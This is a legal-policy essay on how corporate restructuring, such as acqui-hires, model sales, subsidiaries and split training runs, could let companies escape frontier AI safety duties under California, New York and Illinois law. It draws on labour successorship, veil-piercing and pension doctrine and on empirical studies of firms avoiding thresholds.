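In March 2024 Microsoft hired Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan, two founders of the start-up Inflection AI, along with most of its roughly 70 employees. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650 million, mostly for a non-exclusive licence to its models. Inflection continued under a new chief executive and turned to selling AI to businesses.

Microsoft and Inflection had both signed the White House's voluntary commitments in July 2023, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Two months after the deal, both signed at Seoul. Inflection's co-founder Reid Hoffman, who also sat on Microsoft's board, said in the announcement that Inflection looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the next summit. But *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published safety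 policies, including Microsoft but not Inflection.

The most likely explanation is innocent, since the commitments cover only highly capable general-purpose models and a company that has lost most of its researchers may have none to write a framework about. But the case shows how a commitment can stay with a company after the work it covers has moved elsewhere. The move did little damage because the researchers went to another signatory. If they had gone to a non-signatory, the commitments would no longer have covered their work. Researchers also moved to signatories when Amazon hired much of the start-up Adept in June 2024 and Google did the same with Character.AI that August. Amazon and Google had signed at Seoul, but neither start-up had.

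Competition authorities worried that deals like these were mergers in another form, and they responded more sharply. In September 2024 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority decided that Microsoft taking on Inflection's team and know-how counted as a merger. It then cleared the deal because it found no realistic threat to competition. The authority looked at what Microsoft obtained instead of whether Inflection still existed, and labour law takes a similar approach.

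### A new company that is really the old one

The alter ego doctrine deals with an employer that closes and reopens under another name. In *Southport Petroleum v. NLRB* (1942), the labour board had ordered a Texas refinery to reinstate workers it had dismissed for union activity. The company replied that it had no jobs to give because it had distributed its property to its shareholders, who had passed the refinery to a new Delaware corporation. The U.S. Supreme Court let the order stand. A genuine change of ownership would have ended the duty to reinstate, but the duty would continue if the new company was only "a disguised continuance of the old employer".

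The labour board now compares the two companies' management, business purpose, operations, equipment, customers, supervision and ownership. If the companies are substantially the same, the new one has all the old one's obligations, including those under a union contract.

Courts disagree about whether the owner must also have meant to escape its obligations, and the circuits covering the three frontier states take different approaches. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, treats intent as relevant but not necessary. The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, treats an unlawful motive as critical. When an owner runs union and non-union firms side by side, the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, asks whether the non-union firm is a sham to avoid union obligations. The Fourth Circuit took a middle course in *Alkire v. NLRB* (1983), asking whether the old employer gained a foreseeable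 benefit from shedding its labour obligations, whatever its motive.

Suppose Lab's founders form Lab Two in December 2027, a month before the Illinois audit duty begins. They give it Lab's weights, researchers, chip contracts and customers, then dissolve Lab. Read literally, the state laws don't cover Lab Two, because it has never trained anything. A court applying the Second Circuit's version would treat Lab Two as Lab and attribute Lab's training run to it, whatever the founders' reasons. Under the Seventh Circuit's version, the state would need evidence of intent, and the timing would help to show it. If the founders could show that a tax adviser had recommended the change a year earlier, the state might well lose.

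The xAI changes show why the intent requirement matters. When owners have documented tax and debt reasons for a new structure, the change will usually count as legitimate under a test based on motive. The duty would then lapse without anyone trying to escape it, even though the model and its risks are the same.

### What passes to a genuine buyer

If the new owner is a real stranger, labour law divides the old employer's duties and passes on only some of them.

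In *NLRB v. Burns* (1972), the Burns company won a contract to guard a Lockheed site in California that another firm had been guarding. Of the 42 guards Burns used, 27 had worked there for the old firm, whose workers had recently voted for a union. The Supreme Court held that Burns had to bargain with the union but did not have to honour the union's contract with the old firm. The Court reasoned that binding a buyer to the old terms could stop it from making the changes needed to save a failing business.

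Under *Fall River Dyeing v. NLRB* (1987), the duty to bargain with a union passes to a new company if there is "substantial continuity" between the old and new businesses and a majority of the new workforce worked for the old one. In that case, a Massachusetts textile dyeing firm closed, and about seven months later a new company reopened its plant with the same machines. At the new company's first full shift, 36 of the 55 workers came from the old firm. The Court thought the rule fair because a buyer chooses whether to keep the business going and use the trained workforce. A buyer can also use that choice to avoid the old firm's obligations. In *Howard Johnson v. Detroit Local Joint Executive Board* (1974), the buyer of a motel and restaurant had hired only 9 of the 53 former employees, and the Court held that it did not have to arbitrate under the old union contract.

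Violations that happened before the sale follow a different rule. In *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), the Court let the board hold the buyer responsible alongside the seller. Golden State Bottling had unlawfully dismissed a driver, and the board had ordered it to take him back with pay. It then sold the business to another company, which knew about the order and kept the business running without interruption. The buyer could protect itself by paying less for the business or having the seller promise to cover the cost.

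The state frontier laws have nothing like the federal Family and Medical Leave Act's treatment of successors. That act defines an employer to include "any successor in interest", and under the Department of Labor's rules, a successor must continue leave that began under the old employer even if the successor is too small for the act to cover.

| What the old employer owed | Does it pass to a genuine buyer? | Counterpart for Lab |
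|---|---|---|
| Bargaining with the union | Yes, if the business continues and most of the workforce came with it | Having a safety framework and reporting incidents |
| The terms of the union contract | No, unless the buyer accepts them | The particular promises in Lab's framework |
| A remedy for an earlier violation | Yes, if the buyer knew of it and continued the business | A fine for breaching the framework |
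| Leave already under way | Yes, even if the buyer is below the threshold | A report already due on an accident |

The division between the first two rows suits frontier AI fairly well. A buyer with its own safety team may have good reasons to replace Lab's framework, and forcing it to run two systems might make the model less safe. But the buyer shouldn't be able to run the model with no framework. However, *Burns* would let a buyer replace a strict framework with a weak one on its first day. Requiring the buyer to follow Lab's framework until it had published its own, with reasons for the differences, would fix most of this problem.

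### Selling the model

Suppose Lab, an independent company with $600 million in yearly revenue, sells its model outright to Parent, which has never trained a frontier model. Parent gets the weights, brand and customers, but the researchers stay at Lab.

Under ordinary company law, someone who buys property doesn't, by default, take on the seller's debts. The usual exceptions, none of which fits here, are that the buyer agreed to take them on, the deal amounted to a merger, the buyer is merely a continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud on creditors.

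Lab is still a frontier developer in California and New York, but it no longer has the model. New York requires a developer to report incidents involving "its" frontier models, so Lab would argue that the model is now Parent's. Parent would answer that it isn't a frontier developer, because it has trained nothing. If both are right, nobody has to report an accident. Parent might become a frontier developer if it trained the model further and a court added Lab's computing operations to Parent's. Parent's status is similarly unclear under Europe's definition, because Parent neither developed the model nor had it developed.

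If the buyer is already a large frontier developer, the purchased model would probably be one of "its" models, and the buyer's framework would have to cover it. So the duties would survive a sale to an experienced lab but lapse on a sale to a newcomer, even though the newcomer is the riskier owner.

Successorship doctrine would do little to preserve these duties. The *Fall River* test depends partly on whether most of the buyer's workers came from the seller, but a model can keep running with few of the people who built it. A version for frontier AI would have to replace this majority rule with a test of whether the buyer runs the same model for much the same customers. *Golden State* would help only if Lab had already broken the law. Even then, New York's attorney general can sue only for civil penalties under the act, so Parent would take on a fine rather than an order to fix the violation.

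Under New York's first bill, in the text from the New York State Senate, if a developer transferred its full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, and kept none of them, the recipient would have become the "large developer" and taken on the act's duties. Parent would have been covered although it had trained nothing and spent nothing on computing power. A seller could not have escaped responsibility by transferring the model while keeping a licence to use it, because keeping any of the rights would have left the duties with the seller.

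That condition could also have produced odd results. If Lab sold everything but kept the right to use the model for research, Lab would still have been the developer, even though Parent held the weights, ran the service and could change the safeguards. A seller could also have passed the duties to a shell company with no staff or money. Extending the duties to the recipient while keeping the seller bound, at least until the recipient had published a framework, would have dealt with both problems.

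The later law dropped the clause. It requires a large frontier developer to renew its disclosure statement, a filing that identifies the company and its main owners, "whenever ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The renewal may alert the state to the transfer, but it doesn't make the new owner responsible for the model. The state may not even get this notice, because the statement is a condition for developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in New York, and a company that has just sold its only one could argue that it no longer does any of these.

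Under the New York State Senate's text, the regulator has one argument against Parent, and it would probably fail. The penalty for operating without a current statement applies to "any person", which could include Parent. But the penalty refers to a statement filed "as required by this section", and the section requires one only from large frontier developers. The penalty also applies to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines.

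| Deal | California and New York today | First New York bill |
|---|---|---|
| Parent buys Lab's shares | Lab, with Parent's revenue counted | Lab |
| Lab merges into Parent | Probably Parent, which takes over Lab's obligations | Probably Parent |
| Parent buys the whole model | Possibly nobody | Parent |
| Parent buys the model, Lab keeps a licence | Possibly nobody; Lab if the model is still "its" model | Lab |
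| Parent licenses the model and hires the staff | Lab | Lab |

### Hiring the researchers

In the last of these deals, Lab keeps its model and its duties but loses most of the people who carried out those duties. Suppose Parent hires 60 of Lab's 70 researchers and takes a non-exclusive licence to the model. Lab's framework still requires it to test the model before each major update, but only ten researchers remain to do so. If Lab skips the tests, it breaks its framework and the state can fine it. Parent can run the same model for its own customers with no duties, because it licensed the model and didn't train it.

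The workforce test from *Fall River* fits this deal better than it fits a sale, since Parent wanted the staff. The result would depend on which group of workers a court counted. The 60 would be a majority in a new lab with 40 of Parent's existing staff, but only 6% of a research division of 1,000. Parent could spread them through the larger division for ordinary business reasons or to avoid the duty. Microsoft put Suleyman in charge of a division that also ran existing products such as Copilot and Bing, so Inflection's former staff were probably a minority there.

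A more basic obstacle is that successorship law developed for businesses that one employer leaves and another takes over, and here Lab is still open. A court would find it hard to say that Parent had succeeded to Lab's duties while Lab still owed them. A legislature could avoid the question by giving duties to any company that both licenses a frontier model and hires a large share of the team that built it, much as the UK authority treated that combination as a merger. Or it could give some duties to anyone who operates a frontier model at scale, regardless of whom they had hired.

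## Reaching the parent: liability, clauses against avoidance, and disclosure

Even when a safety duty clearly falls on Lab, the threat of a fine or lawsuit deters it only if it has something to lose. Shareholders normally lose no more than they put into a company, so Parent can limit its losses by placing a risky activity in a subsidiary that owns very little.

Suppose Lab has $5 million in the bank and licenses its model from Parent, which owns the weights. Skipping a round of safety tests would save the group $10 million and raise the chance of a $1 billion accident by two percentage points. That adds $20 million of expected harm, so a business that had to pay for the whole accident would run the tests. But if only Lab has to pay, the group can lose only $5 million, and a two-point higher chance of losing it costs $100,000 on average. Economists call this the judgment proof problem, after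 a 1986 paper by Steven Shavell.

Parent would have other reasons to be careful. An accident could destroy a valuable business, and Parent would probably pay a $1 million state fine to keep Lab open. The problem is more serious for damages, because a large accident would cost far more than Lab has. The New York and Illinois laws give victims no new right to sue, but they leave ordinary negligence law in place.

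A company's lack of money weakens court orders less than it weakens fines. The RAISE Act that Hochul signed in December 2025 let the attorney general seek an injunction, and officers who defy an injunction risk punishment for contempt however little money their company has. The act that replaced it provides only for civil penalties.

### Veil piercing

A court that pierces the corporate veil lets a company's creditors collect from its owners. Courts reserve this for abuses of the corporate form, and they often don't count a company's shortage of money as an abuse.

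*Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966) arose after a New York taxi ran down a pedestrian, Walkovszky. The cab belonged to one of ten companies in which Carlton held shares. Each company owned two cabs and carried only the $10,000 of liability insurance that the law required. Walkovszky sued Carlton personally and argued that the ten companies were really one business.

New York's highest court held that this argument, even if true, wouldn't reach Carlton. If the companies were fragments of a larger business, the larger business would owe the money, so Walkovszky could pursue the other nine companies. To collect from Carlton, he had to show that Carlton was running the business in a personal capacity and using the companies as dummies. The low insurance didn't change this, because the legislature had set the minimum and could raise it. Judge Keating dissented, on the ground that owners who deliberately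 leave a company too poor to meet foreseeable claims should answer for them. (Walkovszky later amended the complaint, and the courts let the new version go ahead.)

The argument about fragments might work better against Parent than it did against Carlton, because Parent is a company in the group and may well be the larger business. But the frontier laws set no minimum capital or insurance for developers, so a court could again leave the problem of underfunded companies to the legislature.

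Courts also commonly apply the law of the state where a company was formed, which for most large American companies is Delaware. In *Fletcher v. Atex* (1995), the Second Circuit applied Delaware law and refused to hold Kodak liable for injuries that workers blamed on a subsidiary's keyboards. Kodak owned all of the subsidiary, managed its cash centrally and had to approve its major spending. The court considered this normal for a parent, and would probably view Lab's dependence on Parent's chips and money the same way.

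Louisiana has narrowed the doctrine by statute. The Louisiana Legislature's *Act 277 (SB 10)* (2024) lists nine links between companies that do not by themselves justify disregarding their separateness. They include common control, shared directors, shared offices, a central accounting system, financing by the parent, and one company getting all its business from an affiliate. Most of what a regulator could show about Parent and Lab is on this list, so a group might choose to form Lab in Louisiana.

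However, the act does not affect any law or regulation that permits or requires treating a group of companies as one. An express rule on affiliates in a frontier AI statute would therefore still work, which is a good reason to include one instead of relying on judges.

### The parent's own conduct

A parent company can also be liable for its own actions, without a court piercing the corporate veil. *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998) concerned a polluted chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan. A subsidiary of CPC International, later renamed Bestfoods, had run the plant. Federal law makes the "operator" of a polluting facility pay to clean it up.

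The Supreme Court held that CPC wasn't an operator merely because it controlled the subsidiary. It would be one if it had itself managed or directed the plant's operations related to pollution, such as waste disposal or decisions about complying with environmental rules.

Several people held posts at both companies. The Court presumed they were acting for the subsidiary when they made its decisions, so their involvement was weak evidence against CPC. But one CPC manager, who had no post at the subsidiary, had played a conspicuous part in managing the plant's toxic risks. The Court sent the case back for the lower courts to consider whether this made CPC an operator.

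For Parent and Lab, a similar approach would look at who did the safety work. If two of Parent's executives sit on Lab's board, a court would presume that they are acting for Lab when they vote. If Parent's own security team holds the model weights, that would be much stronger evidence against Parent. A cautious parent could respond by giving everyone who makes safety decisions a second job at Lab. The next section covers how parents reacted to *Bestfoods*.

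The reasoning in *Bestfoods* depends on the word "operator", though. The frontier safety duties fall on whoever trained the model, so controlling testing or security wouldn't bring Parent within the definition. For that reasoning to apply, a legislature would have to impose duties on companies that operate frontier models as well as on those that train them.

### The clause New York dropped

The original March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *A. 6453* addressed subsidiaries too poor to pay what they owed. A court would have had to "disregard corporate formalities and impose joint and several liability on affiliated entities" if it found that the companies had designed their structure to "purposely and unreasonably limit or avoid liability" and that the structure would, as a result, frustrate recovery of penalties, damages or injunctive relief. The state could then have collected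 the full amount from any of the companies.

The clause's reach depended mostly on the word "unreasonably", since every subsidiary limits its owner's liability. Leaving Lab with $5 million while Parent owned the weights might be unreasonable, but giving Lab enough money and insurance for foreseeable accidents probably wouldn't be. The clause also referred to steps taken in "the development of the corporate structure", which fits founding a subsidiary with no money better than slowly draining one that started out well funded.

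More importantly, the clause dealt only with collecting money and enforcing orders after a violation. It wouldn't have made Parent write a safety protocol or treated two companies as one when deciding whether the law covered them. If Lab and Tuner had each spent $80 million training the same model, neither would have passed the bill's $100 million spending threshold, so there would have been no violation and no penalty to recover. The clause also applied only "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and Parent could have argued that this phrase restored the ordinary limits on veil piercing.

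A neighbouring provision would have voided any contract that made customers take on the developer's liability in exchange for access to its model. A lab could not, for example, have required a reseller to pay its fines in order to get the model.

Both provisions came from California. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) summarises an early version of the clause on corporate formalities, and the bill that reached Newsom, the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, contained a clause almost identical to New York's. The clause would have mattered more in California, because SB 1047 would also have let the attorney general recover damages, including punitive damages. Newsom vetoed the bill, and SB 53 doesn't have the clause.

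New York's bill still had the clause in the amended text of 3 June 2025 but not in that of 10 June, according to the dates in BillTrack50's *NY S06953* (2025), and the legislature passed the bill two days later. The law that Governor Hochul signed on 19 December, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), therefore does not contain it. Neither the law's 2026 replacement, in the New York State Senate's text, nor the Illinois law has an equivalent clause.

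The change was easy to miss. *New York's RAISE Act's Implications for AI Companies* (Palfreyman, 2026) wrongly says that the signed law lets regulators pierce the corporate veil in cases of bad-faith structuring. The article seems to combine several versions of the bill.

The sponsors don't appear to have explained the deletion publicly. In a May 2025 letter opposing the bill, the R Street Institute's *Opposing Assembly Bill A. 6453 / S. 6953 (RAISE Act)* (2025), eight industry and policy groups and one individual objected to the audits, to liability for other people's misuse of a model, and to fines tied to spending on computing power. They didn't mention the deleted clause. The June amendments addressed several of these objections. The first set replaced the spending-based fines with fixed sums, and the second removed the audits, the whistleblower protections and both provisions on shifting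 or avoiding liability.

According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the bill's Assembly sponsor, Alex Bores, said that existing labour law already covered most of what the whistleblower section did. That doesn't explain why the clause on corporate structure was dropped. Hochul's complaint that the bill lacked "adequate specificity", which DWT quotes, came six months too late to be the reason. The most likely explanation is that the sponsors gave the clause up when they narrowed the bill generally just before the vote. They may have thought it expendable because the ordinary law of veil piercing would still apply.

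### Three ways to write a rule against avoidance

A replacement clause could use a fixed ownership share, a control standard or a purpose test. American pension law combines a fixed share with a purpose test. An employer that leaves a pension plan shared by several employers may owe part of the plan's shortfall, so corporate groups have a reason to leave the debt with a subsidiary that can't pay.

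Under the fixed-share rule, businesses under common control count as one employer, and each of them owes the whole debt. A parent and its subsidiary are under common control if the parent owns at least 80% of the subsidiary. Liability does not depend on who managed the subsidiary or why the group set it up. If Parent wholly owned Lab, Tuner and Seller, each of the four would be liable for Lab's fines.

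Such a rule is easy for honest firms to apply, but it can be harsh. A supermarket chain in the same group would owe the fine for a training run it knew nothing about. A parent that sold 21% of Lab to outsiders, however, would owe nothing.

Under the purpose test, if a principal purpose of a transaction is to "evade or avoid" pension liability, a court must apply the law as though the transaction hadn't happened. In *Santa Fe Pacific v. Central States* (1994), the Seventh Circuit upheld applying this test to a group that had sold the shares of a trucking subsidiary. Avoiding pension liability didn't have to be the only purpose of the sale.

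The dispute over Scott Brass, a bankrupt metals company, shows how a structure can escape both rules. Two investment funds run by Sun Capital bought the company, one taking 70% and the other 30%, so neither owned as much as 80%. When the company failed in 2008, it owed a pension fund about $4.5 million. In 2013 the First Circuit, another federal appeals court, held that the purpose test didn't help the pension fund, because ignoring the 70/30 split wouldn't have made either investment fund the owner of the whole company. The court would have had to invent a purchase that never took place. In 2019 it also refused to treat the two investment funds as a partnership that owned the whole company.

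The same difficulty would arise if Lab and Tuner divided a training run. If a court ignored the handover to Tuner, Lab's base model would remain at 9 × 10^25 operations, still under the threshold. An AI version of the purpose test would therefore have to let courts treat the companies as one, as well as ignore a deal. The UK's general anti-abuse rule for tax has some of this flexibility, because it allows any adjustments that are "just and reasonable".

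A purpose test costs honest firms little while they are planning, but a dispute can be expensive because a regulator will want to see years of emails about why the group chose its structure. Like other tests of motive, a purpose test also favours groups that have documented a good business reason for their choices.

A control standard would need the least new drafting. The state laws already define affiliates by control, so a legislature could add one sentence making every affiliate liable for a large developer's fines. That would cover the parent with a 79% holding, and some parents with much less. But the uncertainty about how control applies to joint ventures and vetoes would remain, with more money at stake, and a passive investor might give up useful oversight of Lab to avoid liability.

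| Parent's position | Fixed 80% share | Control standard | Purpose test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bought all of Lab as a start-up | Liable | Liable | Not liable |
| Split Lab off a month before an audit duty began, and kept all of it | Liable | Liable | Probably liable |
| Owns 79% after selling 21% to outsiders | Not liable | Liable | Liable if avoidance was a principal purpose of the sale |
| Owns 50%, with an equal partner | Not liable | Uncertain | Liable if avoidance was a principal purpose of the venture |
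| Owns 30%, with vetoes | Not liable | Uncertain | Liable if avoidance was a principal purpose of the arrangement |

It seems best to hold a parent liable above a fixed ownership share and to apply a purpose test to stakes just below it, as long as courts can add related owners' stakes together. Without that power, AI companies' owners could avoid liability as the Sun Capital funds did, by splitting ownership so that each stake falls below the threshold.

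At the federal level, Ball's 2025 draft statute has an affiliate rule with a 25% threshold for control. The 10^25-operation cutoff that Sacks criticised in November 2026 would cover both Lab and Tuner in the divided training run without such a rule, because their 9 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^25 operations would each exceed it.

### How large the fines are, and whose revenue counts

A rule that reaches Parent matters more when the fine is large. Suppose Lab's model took 2 × 10^26 operations and cost about $200 million to train, and Parent has $3 billion in yearly revenue. These are the maximum fines that Lab would face under the current laws, the earlier New York texts and SB 1047:

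| Law or bill | First violation | Each later violation |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million | $1 million |
| New York from 2027, and Illinois | $1 million | $3 million |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | €15 million, or about $90 million if Parent's revenue counts | Same |
| New York as signed in December 2025 | $10 million | $30 million |
| New York's original bill | $10 million (5% of training cost) | $30 million (15%) |
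| SB 1047, vetoed | $20 million (10% of training cost) | $60 million (30%) |

SB 1047's percentages would have applied only to violations that caused harm or created an imminent threat to public safety. A fine based on training cost has an advantage over fixed or revenue-based fines, because a company can't reduce it by moving customers or income to a sister company. The R Street letter argued that such fines penalise the resources that drive research.

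In the three states, Parent's revenue determines whether Lab faces a fine, but not how large the fine can be. The European limit for providers of general-purpose models is 3% of "their" worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Read literally, "their" means the provider's own turnover. Lab has none, so its limit would be €15 million.

The AI Act's fines for other AI systems refer instead to the turnover of an "undertaking". In EU competition law, that term means a whole economic unit, even if it contains several companies. The EU's Court of Justice used this meaning in *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) to set the maximum fine under data protection law. If it did the same for general-purpose models, the maximum would be 3% of Parent's $3 billion turnover, or $90 million. The Commission could reasonably argue for this reading, since otherwise a group could reduce its maximum fine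 by booking sales through another of its companies, but the wording favours Lab. Even if the Commission won, the higher limit alone wouldn't make Parent liable for the fine.

If a state raised its fines to this level without adding a rule on affiliates, it might make the original problem worse, because the larger the fine, the more a group gains by keeping few assets in Lab.

### How a regulator would find out

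A rule against avoidance is of little use if the regulator doesn't know that Parent and Lab are connected. New York's main tool is the disclosure statement that every large frontier developer must file. Under the New York State Senate's text, the statement must give the developer's address and all the names it does business under, which would help the regulator keep track of a company that often changes its name, as xAI has.

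If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement must also list everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more or held one in the previous five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the statement need only list holders of 50% or more. A private developer with a publicly traded parent seems to fall under both rules, and it would prefer the shorter list.

The developer must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or the model changes hands. The penalty for failing to file, or to correct false information, is up to $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The state publishes a list of the developers that have filed, so a competitor or a journalist can notice who is missing. The Illinois General Assembly's text has nearly the same requirement, but with yearly renewal.

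The statement works well for a developer that admits to being large. But a group that believes it has avoided the $500 million threshold doesn't file one, so the state gets no information about the structures most likely to be evasive. The list also covers owners but not sister companies, so Tuner and Seller wouldn't appear on it. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It would be useful to require any developer that has trained a frontier model to file a chart of its whole group, with each company's revenue and computing power.

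General company registers won't fill the gap. Since March 2025, only companies formed abroad have had to report their owners to the US Treasury, as Riker Danzig's *A Holiday Present for New York LLCs* (2025) explains. New York's legislature responded with a bill to extend the state's own register to companies formed in the United States, but Governor Hochul vetoed it.

Illinois's yearly audits, which begin in 2028, should reveal more about how a group works. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority over its employees and contractors. If Parent stores the weights for Lab, Parent is arguably a contractor, and an audit would show that Lab's safety officer can't give orders to Parent's security team. The auditor must also describe any material departure from the law and the developer's reasons for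 it.

The audit checks whether Lab complied with its duties, so it wouldn't normally examine why Parent set Lab up. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, but the duty to have an audit falls on Lab, and Parent might refuse to hand over its own files. The state could fine Lab for an incomplete audit, but Lab might not be able to pay.

Employees are the most likely source of evidence about motive. Illinois prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" who reports a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give the employee monthly updates on the investigation.

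But covered employees are those responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. The person who knows why Parent created Lab probably works in Parent's tax or legal department, and so falls outside the definition both because of their job and because they don't work for Lab. New York's original bill also protected the staff of a developer's contractors, which might have included Parent's security team, but that section was removed. New York now relies on its general whistleblower law, which covers workers in any kind of job, including independent contractors and former employees. A tax adviser who reasonably believed that the split broke the law would therefore have a better claim to protection in New York than under Illinois's special rule.

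## Do companies restructure to escape duties, and do the tests stop them?

Studies from other fields show that companies do restructure to escape legal duties. Some split one business into several, but the one study that measures splitting directly found a small effect. Where researchers have looked, misreporting a number or moving workers to another firm's books has been much more common. Courts disregard company structure in roughly a fifth to a half of the cases they decide. Most of this evidence comes from thousands of ordinary firms, so it needs some adjustment before it can be applied to AI developers.

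### Parents that no longer expect to pay

The 1998 *Bestfoods* ruling, which narrowed when a parent company must pay to clean up its subsidiary's pollution, created a natural experiment because it changed little in the federal circuits that already required veil piercing. In the other circuits, which contained about half of the American plants that report toxic releases, a parent could previously be liable if it controlled the subsidiary, or in some circuits if it merely had the power to.

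*The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) compared the two groups of plants from 1994 to 2003. The sample covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. After the ruling, plants in the first group increased their toxic releases to the ground by 5% to 9% relative to the second. They also made 15% to 17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production methods. Output and employment didn't measurably change, so the extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on prevention. The increase was concentrated in financially weak subsidiaries, the ones whose debts a parent might otherwise have to pay.

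This suggests that a test for holding a parent company liable can change behaviour without many lawsuits. Companies spent more on prevention while the two broader tests that the Supreme Court rejected applied. Those tests resemble the control standard that a state could use to make affiliates liable for a lab's fines.

The study relies on plants' own emissions reports, and its estimate depends on a minority of observations because almost 85% show no releases to the ground. More importantly for AI, Akey and Appel measured how parents treated their existing subsidiaries after the ruling. They didn't measure whether parents created new ones, or moved managers onto a subsidiary's payroll to avoid looking like an operator.

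A later ruling gives evidence in the other direction. In 2008 the *Apex Oil* decision made it harder for some companies to shed cleanup duties in bankruptcy, which left less for their lenders. According to *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022), lenders charged those companies more, and companies near bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question polluted less. A lab's lenders might react similarly if safety liabilities survived its bankruptcy.

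Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied whether firms use small companies to avoid liability for hazards, such as toxic substances, that cause disease only many years later. A large firm can hand hazardous work to a small company, which may have closed by the time anyone falls ill. Liability for these diseases expanded in the early 1970s. Comparing industries, they estimated that the incentive to avoid this liability had increased the number of small corporations in the United States by roughly 20% between 1967 and 1980.

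That is a large effect, but the evidence for it is indirect. The study counts small companies in risky industries but doesn't trace where each one came from, so it can't distinguish an independent start-up from a company that a large firm set up to hold its liabilities. Small companies may also have multiplied in those industries for reasons the comparison missed.

Parent liability may also affect how closely parents supervise their subsidiaries. A study of corporate groups in sixteen countries, summarised in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Enterprise Liability and the Organization of Production Across Countries* (2018), scored how readily each country's law holds a parent liable for its subsidiaries. A one-point higher score was associated with a 49% lower limit on what a subsidiary could invest without asking headquarters.

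This bears on the worry that a parent will give up useful safety oversight of a lab to avoid being responsible for it. Parents seem to control their subsidiaries more closely where they are likely to be liable anyway. But the study only partly addresses the worry, which concerns tests that impose liability because a parent supervises, whereas the score measures the overall strength of liability. The result is also a correlation between countries that differ in many other ways. The study also found that separating risky assets into subsidiaries helps groups grow, so making the separation less effective would sacrifice some of that growth.

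### Thresholds: shrinking, misreporting and splitting

French companies take on several duties when they reach 50 employees, such as setting up a works council (an elected body that represents staff) and sharing profits with workers. Far more companies report 49 employees than 50. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) uses this pattern to estimate the cost of the duties, drawing on tax data for about 2.2 million firms a year from 1995 to 2007 and focusing on manufacturing. In its model, the duties are equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour, and the total loss, including from unemployment, is 3.4% of GDP.

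Garicano and colleagues also checked whether the firms with 49 employees were really small or were parts of larger businesses. The pattern appeared among stand-alone companies as well as those in groups, so splitting can't be the whole explanation. When they counted each group's companies together, the break at 50 became less pronounced, which they accept could indicate some restructuring.

A second check is less convincing. They reasoned that splitting would produce a cluster of new companies with 45 to 49 employees, and they found none. But this check would miss a business that wants to grow past 50 and divides into two companies of 25, which is their own example of a split.

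A simpler explanation than shrinking or splitting is that many firms under-reported their headcount. Garicano and colleagues doubted this, partly because France had more than 2,000 inspectors and workers are hard to hide. Askenazy, Breda and colleagues (2022), in *Do French companies under-report their workforce at 49 employees*, tested it by recalculating each company's headcount from the payroll records it files for every employee, using the same definition as the tax form. The spike at 49 disappeared in the recalculated figures. The share of companies that declared fewer workers than their payroll showed rose from about 50% to about 70% at the threshold. Companies one worker over the threshold most often left out one or two workers, and larger companies left out more.

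Payroll records aren't perfect, and few companies declare exactly the number that the records imply. Careless reporting, however, wouldn't suddenly increase at exactly 50.

In practice, companies could avoid the law by underreporting their headcount on the tax form. A false figure there brought no fines, whereas a false payroll record brought heavy ones, and inspectors didn't use the tax form figure. But it was usually the only headcount that unions and employees could find. The share of companies with a works council, or trying to elect one, jumped from around 25% to 60% once the declared headcount passed 49.

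The computing threshold in the state AI laws has a similar weakness. Outsiders can often estimate a developer's revenue, but only the developer knows exactly how many operations it used in training, and a developer that believes it is under 10^26 doesn't have to publish its count. Undercounting, whether by lying or by making favorable assumptions, would be cheaper than restructuring and probably harder to notice.

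Some firms stay small to avoid extra duties. Until 2009, Finnish companies paid a payroll tax rate about 2.5 percentage points higher once their yearly depreciation exceeded €50,500. *Policy Thresholds as Growth Barriers* (Jysmä, Benzarti and Harju, 2026) estimates that this reduced the number of companies above the threshold by 18%. The shortfall extended to companies with depreciation more than eight times the threshold, because a firm that limits its growth one year starts the next year smaller. The paper's model leaves out firms that open or close, so it can't detect splitting. In Peru, extra rules apply from 20 formal employees. *Size Dependent Policies, Informality and Misallocation* (Dabla-Norris, Jaramillo Mayor and colleagues, 2018) finds that firm sizes there are consistent with staying small, hiring informally and splitting into subunits.

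### A direct measure of splitting

*Tax-Motivated Firm Splitting* (Massenz, 2025) tracks individual owners, which shows when one person starts to run a business through two companies. From 2009 the Netherlands taxed company profits at 20% up to €200,000 and 25.5% above that. An owner with €400,000 in profits could save €11,000 a year by dividing the business in two. But until October 2012 a new company needed €18,000 in share capital, plus about €2,000 in set-up costs.

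Massenz compared companies that had earned between €175,000 and €300,000 before the change with companies that had earned between €100,000 and €175,000, using tax records from 2007 to 2018. There were two responses:

- Some groups that already had several companies stopped filing a joint tax return. The share filing jointly fell by 1.8 percentage points, from about 56%.
- Owners set up more companies, but only from 2012, when the capital requirement ended. The number of companies per owner rose by 0.6%, or about six extra companies for every 1,000 owners.

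Total assets and employment didn't change, and the owners didn't move into new industries. The businesses seem to have been divided mainly on paper.

The effect is small, given that the saving would have repaid its cost within two years. The estimate is probably too low, because the data cover only companies whose owners also work in them. The study also can't fully separate the effect of the new tax threshold from that of ending the capital requirement, because it had only two years of data from before the change and the requirement ended soon after the government made the threshold permanent.

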